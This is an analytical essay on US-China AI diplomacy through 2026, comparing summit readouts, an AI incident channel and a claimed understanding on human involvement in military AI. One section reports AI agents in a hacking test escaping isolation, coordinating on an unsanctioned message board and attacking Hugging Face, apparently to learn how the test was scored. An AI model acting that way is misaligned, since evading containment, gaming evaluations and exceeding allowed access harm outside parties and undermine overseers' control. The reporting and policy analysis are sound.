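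On 15 May Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting" (Hunnicutt 2026, Reuters). He said in the same interview that it was up to China whether to buy H200s (*Greer* 2026, Bloomberg Government).

Trump was harder to follow when he spoke to reporters on the flight home. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), he first said that the H200 "didn't come up", then that it did, and that "something could happen on that". On AI, he said that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked what kind, he said "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Asked whether he meant biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he said "could be, yeah".

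Trump said more about hacking, the activity Mythos was most likely to change. He had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, who answered by raising American ones, and he told the reporters that "what they do, we do too". CSIS called this a surprising concession, since American intelligence agencies describe China as the most active cyber threat to the country. Trump didn't claim that either side had agreed to stop its attacks.

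### Comparing the readouts

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), on the afternoon of 14 May. The account lists trade, health, agriculture, tourism, people-to-people ties and law enforcement as areas for more cooperation, and leaves out AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi didn't mention AI either when he went through the results at length the next day in the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

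At the Chinese foreign ministry's regular briefing on 15 May, a Japanese broadcaster asked about AI cooperation, and the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that all parties should promote "AI for good and for all". When The New York Times asked about chip controls, he said China had already made its position clear (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026).

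On 19 May CCTV asked much the same question about AI and got a substantive answer. Guo said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). A report by the news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), went up on the Chinese government's website the same afternoon. CCTV is the state broadcaster, so Beijing had probably chosen that day to confirm the news. Guo described two leading AI powers working together on development and governance, and did not mention guardrails, nonstate actors or who was ahead.

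The White House fact sheet, issued on 17 May, covers poultry and more than 400 beef facilities but does not mention AI or chips. CSIS, writing the week after the summit, knew of no American statement equivalent to the Chinese one. The American record of the AI talks therefore consisted of what Bessent and Trump had told journalists.

The table compares the fact sheet with what Chinese officials published. It draws partly on *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a comparison by The Asia Group, a consultancy.

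| Subject | White House, 17 May | Chinese accounts, 14 to 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Nothing | Nothing in the readout or Wang's briefing; dialogue confirmed on 19 May |
| Chip controls | Nothing | A reference to China's known position, in reply to a reporter |
| Rare earths | China will address American concerns about shortages and about processing equipment | Nothing |
| Tariffs | Nothing | Mutual cuts on some products, with details still under negotiation |
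| Aircraft | China buys 200 Boeings | The purchase, paired with American promises of engines and parts |
| Taiwan | Nothing | "The most important issue" between the two countries |
| Iran | No nuclear weapon; Strait of Hormuz open and free of tolls | Ceasefire and negotiation; strait open as soon as possible |
| Ukraine | Nothing | Both sides want an early end to the war |
| North Korea | A shared goal of denuclearisation | An exchange of views on the Korean Peninsula |
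| The relationship | "Strategic stability", on the basis of "fairness and reciprocity" | "Strategic stability", without that condition |

Some of these gaps are ordinary salesmanship. Fortune (2026) noted that China's commerce ministry announced tariff cuts that the White House left out of its account. Trump said on the plane that nobody had brought tariffs up. The Asia Group suspects that Beijing omitted rare earths from its own account to keep its bargaining position open.

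At Lima the two governments had published a sentence on AI that they had negotiated together, but in Beijing the phrase they shared was "strategic stability", which came from Xi.

### Did the lead bring China to the table?

Bessent's claim has decent support. The agreement came soon after Mythos, and the request in Singapore suggests that Beijing felt disadvantaged without it. Lee thinks the fear of exposure gave China a real incentive to support a protocol covering misuse, escalating cyberattacks, and crisis communication. That fear comes from being behind, because a government with its own equivalent of Mythos could search its networks for flaws and would have less reason to worry about what Americans were finding there.

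But China had already agreed to a second round of AI talks in August 2024, when Wang met Jake Sullivan. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), that round never made it onto the agenda after Trump took office. A Chinese university has reasons to favor this account, but it is consistent with the 2024 Chinese readout and with reports that Trump's team was seeking a channel. If it is right, Washington was the side that had come back to the talks.

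The United States also led in AI in 2024, when the Geneva talks produced no agreement, so having a lead can't explain why the Beijing summit went better. The lead had not obviously grown before Mythos, either. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. If something about the lead changed Beijing's mind, it was one alarming ability that appeared in April.

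An alarming AI capability can give two governments a reason to talk regardless of which country has it. Washington was patching its banks' systems because of an American model, so it was itself worried as it negotiated. The Fudan researchers argue that the two countries should talk because both want to keep terrorists and criminals from using such models. China had also been growing more interested in extreme risks for its own reasons. The day before the summit, Singer noted that Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for these risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had found the results similar to his company's.

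China's closeness to the United States in AI may have done as much to bring about the talks as the American lead did. Bessent gave China's "very advanced" industry as part of his reason for talking, and Trump said much the same when he called the Chinese second and "very strong". The United States would not need to agree guardrails with a country ten years behind. The Fudan researchers went further and took Bessent's interview as the first public American admission that China was a peer that Washington had to include. That overstated his position, because he had just called China substantially behind.

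Bessent said that there would have been no talks if China had been ahead. He may be right, but the United States would then have been the one asking for them, because a rival's model would have just exposed its banks to attack. Mythos probably did make Beijing readier to talk, partly because China didn't have it. The evidence doesn't show that China would have stayed away otherwise.

Any pressure Mythos created was also likely to fade. Yang, Liu and Osawa reported in The Information that its release had prompted DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab that had until then relied on its founder's money, to raise $7.4 billion from outside investors. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reported that Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of the year. But the pressure lasted at least through the summer. The Next Web's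 *China champions open AI to the world* reported that Chinese officials were still privately anxious about the model as Xi prepared for his next meeting with Trump.

### Why nobody proposed a trade

An American negotiator in May could have offered China help against the dangers that Mythos had exposed. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo suggested that Washington at least consider bringing China under "a protective umbrella" for defensive uses. This is close to the incentive in Amodei's entente strategy, although Amodei's company was in a position to offer it in Singapore and refused.

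There were good reasons to withhold Mythos from China. Attackers could use its ability to find software flaws, and access would make the model easier to copy. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" copying of American models. Washington could have offered something smaller, such as early fixes for software that both countries use, and asked for something on safety in return. There is no report that it did, or that the think tank's representative offered anything in exchange for Mythos.

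There are several competing explanations for why chips were absent from the talks. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that Beijing no longer saw relief from the controls as a top priority. On this view, the controls help China's push for self-reliance, and officials can tolerate them as long as Washington doesn't suddenly tighten them. If that is right, the United States would have gained little by offering to relax the controls and might have gained more by threatening to tighten them.

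Trivium's explanation fits Beijing's refusal to let H200s in, but it is probably too simple. Ten days after the summit, the Fudan researchers called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue. At least some Chinese experts, then, still linked chips to the dialogue, and they objected more to the conditions on the H200 licences than to the chips themselves.

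Others stress American reluctance. Marco Rubio said after the summit that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an assessment for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) counted it a success that Washington had won Chinese purchases without conceding anything on national security. But reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because the administration had already licensed the H200 and so had given up the chance to make the licences part of a deal in Beijing.

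AI shared the agenda with the Iran war, Taiwan and trade. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was hurting China's oil supply. Taiwan and the new framework for relations unexpectedly dominated the trip, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from Trump's trip to China* (2026). Harding saw the summit as a "maintenance check" on the 2025 trade truce. In December, the administration had shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a vast Chinese hack of American phone data, partly to protect the truce.

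The crowded agenda explains why AI got so little time, but not why Washington left chips out of the discussion. Trump's attitude to bargaining may partly explain that omission. When reporters asked whether he had pushed Xi to put pressure on Iran, he said he wasn't asking for favours, because "you have to do favors in return". He was talking about the strait, but his account of the AI discussion suggests he was no more interested in trading favours over AI.

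### What the lead got in Beijing

The United States' lead in models gave it something China wanted. Beijing appears to have wanted access to Mythos, and it certainly had reason to want protection from what others might do with the model. Chips mattered less than they had in Geneva.

Washington offered neither access nor protection, and it did not publicly threaten to withhold them unless China cooperated. Anthropic made its own decision to turn down the think tank, and the H200 licences did not depend on the talks.

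Bessent asked for cooperation on best practices to keep powerful models from nonstate actors. This request could have become a safety concession if he had named the models that Chinese labs should stop publishing, or the tests they should run before publishing, but in public he stated only the aim.

China agreed to a dialogue with no date or agenda, and the two governments did not settle its form until September. The agreement was a useful step after two years without a dialogue. But Beijing had already accepted a second round more than a year and a half before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the American lead was probably not needed to secure its agreement in May.

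## The Washington summit of September 2026 and the AI incident channel

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, four months after the Beijing summit. During the visit, the two governments named their AI dialogue, chose a month for its next session, and agreed to set up the AI incident channel. Washington proposed the channel and Beijing accepted it within a week, which at first looks like a result of the American lead in AI.

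### From July to New York

By July, people in Washington were discussing the purpose of the new talks. Former officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, thought the talks would help the United States learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington could benefit in this way even if China conceded nothing, as long as China took part.

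In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments to exchange technical best practices and not to attempt anything like arms control. They suggested discussing shared problems such as cyberattacks, AI help with weapons, and unreliable systems, and wanted to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Their advice would make the talks easier to hold but leave almost nothing for either side to trade.

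The two governments quarrelled in the weeks before the summit. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called this "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

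Some in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to protect a lead. In May, the Fudan researchers had already read Bessent's interest in talks as an admission that Washington could not leave China out. Both interpretations make the United States look weaker than Bessent had claimed, because a country confident of staying ahead has less need to ask its rival for help or a pause. A week before the summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem.

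On Sunday 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent told reporters afterwards that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press story in ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He wanted the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua's account mentioned AI but not the proposal.

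That day, Bessent also announced that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in about two months. The presidents therefore confirmed what their negotiators had largely settled beforehand.

Washington may have wanted more. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report from earlier in the month that the American side would ask AI labs in both countries to share information about threats. The two governments did not mention labs in what they later published on AI.

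Stanciuc also reports that Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. This remark matters most for the question of leverage because Beijing had wanted to reopen that subject more consistently than any other.

### One agreement under two names

The White House released a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The next day, China published a list of eight outcomes, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh on the list. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which the table compares.

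| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
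| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for SI incidents | An agreement to establish one for AI incidents |

The two passages are so similar, apart from the names, that the negotiators must have worked from a common draft, as they did on the nuclear sentence in Lima. This is an improvement on May, when the White House's fact sheet left out AI.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. It doesn't mean superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense, and the dialogue is not confined to such systems. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term. China's list doesn't record that agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The word matters little, but the discrepancy shows that one government's account of a concession may not be supported by the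 other's.

Neither passage on AI contains the word "safety" or commits anyone to a test, a limit or a rule. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, seemed to want to avoid such commitments. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China has long preferred to govern AI through the United Nations, so he was probably warning Beijing as well as reassuring Americans.

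China's list ends with a separate promise between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum would help in a crisis such as a collision between two warships, while the AI channel is for incidents that may begin in a company's data centre, where neither side's military officers would see them.

### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel lets officials in one country explain what happened when an AI system there does something dangerous that could spread to the other country or look like an attack on it, before officials in the other country have to guess. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that this could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, when the danger is miscalculation. He thought the two countries could do it without trusting each other, as long as they recognised their shared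 vulnerabilities.

Sun listed three requirements: contact points, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. A working channel needs five things in all, and by mid-November the governments had published very little about any of them.

| What the channel needs | What goes wrong without it | What was public by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | The two sides watch for different events | No agreed definition; Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security |
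| A threshold | Officials send trivial warnings or hold back serious ones | Only Bessent's word "serious" |
| Named offices | A warning reaches someone who can't act on it | None |
| A time limit | The warning arrives after the damage | None, though Bessent wanted warnings to be prompt |
| A duty to answer | The sender can't tell whether anyone has understood | None |

Stan points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each government would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that no public statement identified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have settled some of this privately. Countries have good reasons to keep the channel's phone numbers secret, but they could name the responsible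 ministry without revealing much.

Bessent's remarks suggest that the two sides agreed to have a channel before they agreed how it would work. A week after the summit, he was still planning to propose a notification process and said he thought Beijing would accept it (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, he again said the two governments planned to establish the channel (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He also wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before their release. That would be more ambitious, because a government that agreed to such assessments might have to hold a model back.

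Bessent's position, as EconoTimes summarised it, was that each side "should be able to" send prompt warnings about its models. That is much weaker than requiring warnings, because a government could still keep an embarrassing discovery to itself.

The two countries have had trouble before with the last item in the table. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok cite this as an example of the patchy record of direct lines between Washington and Beijing. A channel with no agreed procedure for answering could fail in the same way, and one side might take the other's silence as hostile.

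#### The comparison with the nuclear hotline

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that an American official compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, since the hotline did not limit anyone's weapons either. But the memorandum that established the hotline was much more specific. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It set out the cable route and the equipment, and required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

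The hotline needed no definition of an incident because the leaders decided for themselves when to write, usually about a crisis both could already see. With AI, one government may know about an accident for weeks before the other suspects anything, or a company may know and tell neither. A promise to report incidents therefore matters more for the AI channel than a good connection.

A less famous agreement from 1971 is a closer model. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That promise contains a definition, a threshold, a deadline and a duty to warn. An equivalent for AI would be harder to write, because a possible nuclear detonation is far easier to recognise than a model that has escaped its developers' control.

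### Would the channel have covered Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the company was testing their hacking skills. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own.) METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

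The United States and China had no incident channel in July. If they had, the break-in would have been the right kind of event for it, because Bessent told Axios that the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents. It is harder to judge whether the break-in was serious enough. The victim was a private company, and the agents were apparently cheating on a test, which doesn't sound like a threat to national security. But hundreds of agents had escaped their confinement, organised themselves and attacked an outsider. Chinese and American developers both publish models on Hugging Face, so the harm could have crossed borders quickly if the agents had tampered with those models.

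Although a warning would have been sensible, nothing either government had published by mid-November would have required one. Two careful officials could have read Bessent's words and disagreed about whether a warning was required.

The United States would presumably have sent the warning, since Bessent described warnings from each government about its own models, and these were American. But OpenAI ran the agents, so officials in Washington could not have warned anyone until OpenAI or Hugging Face told them. Then some office would have had to decide that the attack was serious and contact Beijing. The Treasury led the talks, but it does not normally handle hacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency or the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models would be a more natural choice. The administration had not publicly named any of the three for this role.

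Lim and Kok identify the absence of private companies as a gap in the proposal. This example shows why, since governments can't share news of an incident at a lab until the lab reports it. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called for governments and infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for sharing threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Such channels would have to carry a company's report of an incident to its own government before anyone could pass it on to China.

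The American official with the news would also have had reasons to withhold it. To explain the break-in, he would have had to admit that a leading American lab had lost control of its agents, and perhaps reveal the still-unpatched vulnerability they had used. He would have been giving this information to a government that Washington regularly accuses of hacking.

The channel would have been far more useful if the same agents had broken into a Chinese platform. Engineers there would have seen a coordinated attack from American computers and could not have quickly told whether it was a runaway test or a US government operation. A message within hours might have stopped Beijing from retaliating. But a guilty government would send the same message, so Beijing would have wanted evidence, such as records of what the agents were doing. Neither government has described a procedure for providing it.

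Bessent's favourite example raises a different problem for drafting the definition. He told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company. If each government had to report only on its own country's models, Washington would have had no duty to tell Beijing about the leak, although it may have heard of it before Beijing did.

### A lead to protect

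Trump explained several times in September why he did not want to go further. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail the United States needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Forlini reported. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that this was China's position too.

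He was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to protect the American lead. He had said that slowing down would help China catch up, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described him as arguing for unfettered development to keep his country's edge. The Reuters report on his meeting with Xi gave the same explanation.

Xi sounded more cautious. He said at the White House that the two countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control", which The Business Times took as a sign of some openness to boundaries. The evidence for this is thin, because Xi didn't offer a limit, and ten days earlier his foreign ministry had dismissed the American debate about slowing down as fearmongering. Trump may have been roughly right about China's position, though Xi expressed it more tactfully.

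Still, Trump's reasoning is awkward for the lead-first strategy, because it makes the lead a reason not to bargain. A president who thinks this way will say the country can't risk giving up any of a small lead, and he may see no need to bargain if the lead is large. It is hard to see what size of lead would make him negotiate.

A president with a two-year lead might feel less pressure. But Trump also says that whoever wins AI wins, and someone who believes that has little reason to slow down when he is close to winning.

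His position has a serious argument behind it. A guardrail that bound American labs while Chinese labs quietly ignored theirs would slow the United States without improving safety. But that risk is a reason to demand ways to check compliance, and there is no public sign that he asked Xi for any.

Bessent was less consistent. When Axios asked him about AI executives who warned that they could lose control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." But he also wanted "safe acceleration" and thought the people at the labs had to accept responsibility. He did not suggest that Washington negotiate a common pace with China.

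China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the new relationship in terms that would rule out a lead-first strategy. In the Chinese list, the two sides agree to build their relationship on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Wang explained that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Washington doesn't understand the word that way. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees the American "zero sum" mindset, the wish to widen the gap with China, as the main problem in their AI competition. This suggests that talking about the lead may discourage China from the cooperation that the lead is supposed to secure.

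### A real gain, or a small one?

Several analysts still thought the summit had achieved something worthwhile. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported no major breakthroughs but cited experts who valued the new working groups because they could stop problems from escalating. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the crisis mechanisms and regular contact between officials as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Stability would then depend less on whether the two presidents got on.

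Chen thought other countries might copy the notification mechanism. He expected substantive results only once the two sides trusted each other, and suggested they might later take up harder subjects, such as AI weapons and the copying of models. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought the mechanism was easily achievable but wondered whether anyone would use it well. He expected little change in the competition between the two countries.

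According to Mills, critics including Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, thought the outcome fell short of what the situation required. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much as a means of competing that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

These people disagree mostly about what to compare the summit with. Measured against the two years when the governments held no formal AI talks, a dialogue with a next session and a plan for a channel is a real gain, and one that can grow. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and that the habit is easier to form before an emergency than during one. A Chinese official who has already met his American counterpart is more likely to take his call in a crisis. But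 Khanna had reason to want more, because none of this makes any model safer before something goes wrong.

### Whether anyone paid for it

There is no sign that either government gave up anything for the channel. Greer had ruled out the chip controls before the summit began. The Chinese list includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce, but it doesn't make the AI channel conditional on either. The White House also reported that China would import American coal and control exports of two more fentanyl ingredients, and these steps look unrelated to the channel too.

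A simpler explanation is that neither government needed a concession to agree to the channel. Each promises warnings and expects to receive them, which is a fair exchange that doesn't require either side to have a lead in AI. China has an interest in hearing about accidents with the most powerful models, which are American. The United States has an interest in hearing about Chinese models, which Bessent described as 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, without guardrails, and available anywhere in the world.

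China had also wanted such a channel for years. At Woodside in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up a sort of "red phone" for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Their interest may have cooled later, since the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed American worries about runaway AI. Even so, Beijing evidently did not need Mythos or a wider American lead to see the value of a hotline.

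Bessent also changed his explanation of China's motives. In May he had said that Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. In October he told Axios that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and that incidents such as the one involving Kimi had made them aware of it. By this later account, China became willing to talk because its own models had become dangerous. If he is right, China's progress did more to bring about the channel than the American lead did.

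Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* describes a proposal from Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States consider loosening its export controls in return for an AI safety pact. The article also quotes Paul Triolo, who worries that Anthropic's approach of publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder. The events of September only partly support his worry. Twelve days after American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying models, He Lifeng was in Manhattan discussing an AI hotline. But talks about inspections or limits on training might have been harder to hold after such an accusation.

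The United States had no reason to make Mallaby's trade for the channel as it stood in September, since China was ready to accept that channel without a concession. The trade might have made sense for a stronger version, with a duty to report incidents within a day and a right to see the evidence. Because Greer excluded the chip controls, nobody found out what China would have wanted in return for accepting such a version.

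### What the lead contributed

The United States' lead in AI still gave it things that China wanted, above all advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Beijing also had reason to want early warning of what the most capable American models might do.

Washington did not offer any of this, and there is no report that it threatened to tighten its controls if China rejected the channel. It explicitly left the chip controls out of the talks.

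The Trump administration asked China to exchange warnings about serious AI incidents, which is a risk-reduction measure rather than a safety concession. Trump opposed new guardrails, so it would have been odd for his negotiators to demand them from Xi.

China's leaders had shown interest in such a channel almost three years before China agreed to it. The American lead in AI may have made the warnings more valuable to Beijing, but there is no good evidence that Beijing would have refused them if the two countries had been equal in AI.

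## The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 and human control of military AI

In September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Eight weeks later his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November, had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's statement is so far the only evidence of the agreement. If both governments mean it, they have extended their limits on military AI beyond nuclear weapons to conventional war for the first time.

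### What Bessent promised beforehand

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. According to The Straits Times, he said the new AI dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also mentioned the incident channel.

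Exchanging best practices is a modest aim. American officials could explain how they test a model for hacking ability, and China might change nothing in response. Still, the published outcomes of the September summit had not mentioned testing. The exchange could be useful even if neither government changes anything at first, because two governments that may one day want to require tests would first need to know what each other's tests measure.

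Bessent spent much of the speech on trade. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the prepared text, covers tariff cuts, soybeans, coal and a new board for investment disputes, but mentions no American offer that depended on Chinese cooperation over AI. Bessent said super intelligence would be a priority in the American consultations with China in Shenzhen, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for the two countries to cooperate and manage their differences.

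### One meeting, two accounts

Trump and Xi met during the annual summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they held hands and briefly hugged but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

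Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC on 20 November, after flying home, and counted it among the trip's main achievements. Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, reported three versions he gave of it. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence) and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

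These rules differ in scope. Requiring a human in every military decision an AI makes would cover an enormous number of small choices, such as which radar blip deserves attention. A ban on autonomy in major actions would not cover those choices. A rule about launching operations would apply only at the start and would not restrict what the AI did afterwards. Loose wording is understandable from a treasury secretary speaking on television, but without a text there is no way to tell which rule the presidents had in mind, or whether they discussed the difference.

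The Chinese government published its account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the evening of the meeting. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account contains nothing about military decisions, autonomy or major operations.

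Xinhua attributes the sentence about human control to Xi alone and does not present it as something the presidents agreed. By contrast, it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and it records Trump's statement that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. Chinese officials evidently listed the commitments they cared about, and human control was not among them.

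Their omission isn't a denial. They published before Bessent spoke, so they weren't answering him, and human control of AI in general would include military AI. But Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, and nobody claimed then that he had agreed to anything about weapons. Bessent may have been describing a private exchange that went further. Or he may have combined Xi's usual sentence with Trump's assent and given a military meaning to words that the Chinese side had left vague.

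The White House does not appear to have published a readout that would settle the matter. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" may mean he had a document in mind, but people often talk that way about things nobody has written down. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

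### Wider than the Lima statement, and looser

In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more but is weaker in almost every other way.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Near-identical sentences from both governments | Bessent's remarks in an interview |
| Commitment | The leaders affirmed a "need" | The leaders "agreed" on what "should" happen |
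| The human's part | "Control" | Being "involved" |
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | Any military decision by AI, or only "major" actions, or only the launch of "major" operations |
| Autonomous AI | Not mentioned | Ruled out for "major" actions |
| Means of checking | None | None described |

The wider scope matters because the Lima sentence did not cover early-warning software or conventional weapons. The new rule covers both if it requires humans to take part in any military decision an AI makes, but it leaves out the warning software if it applies only to the launch of major operations.

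The change from "control" to "involved," by contrast, weakens wording that was already vague in Lima. A person who controls a decision can stop it, but a person can be involved in one just by reading a notification or following an on-screen prompt to press a button.

Neither government is likely to have meant the broadest version. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule requiring a human in every such decision would forbid the automatic setting, and it is hard to imagine either navy giving that up because of a conversation. The word "major" was presumably included to avoid this problem, but each side still decides which of its own operations are major.

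Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin for more than an hour that day and discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). This gave them an unusual chance to make progress on nuclear weapons. Russia had opposed language like the Lima sentence in multilateral bodies, so persuading Putin to accept it would have been a bigger step than having the United States and China reaffirm it. Nothing in Bessent's reported remarks suggests that Trump and Xi persuaded him.

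### A commander and a drone swarm

The open terms become a practical problem with drone swarms, which both armed forces are developing. Suppose a commander sends 200 drones towards a stretch of coast with orders to destroy air-defence radars there within an hour. The enemy jams the radio links. The drones compare their sensor data, identify which objects are probably radars, divide them up and attack without anyone approving any of the targets.

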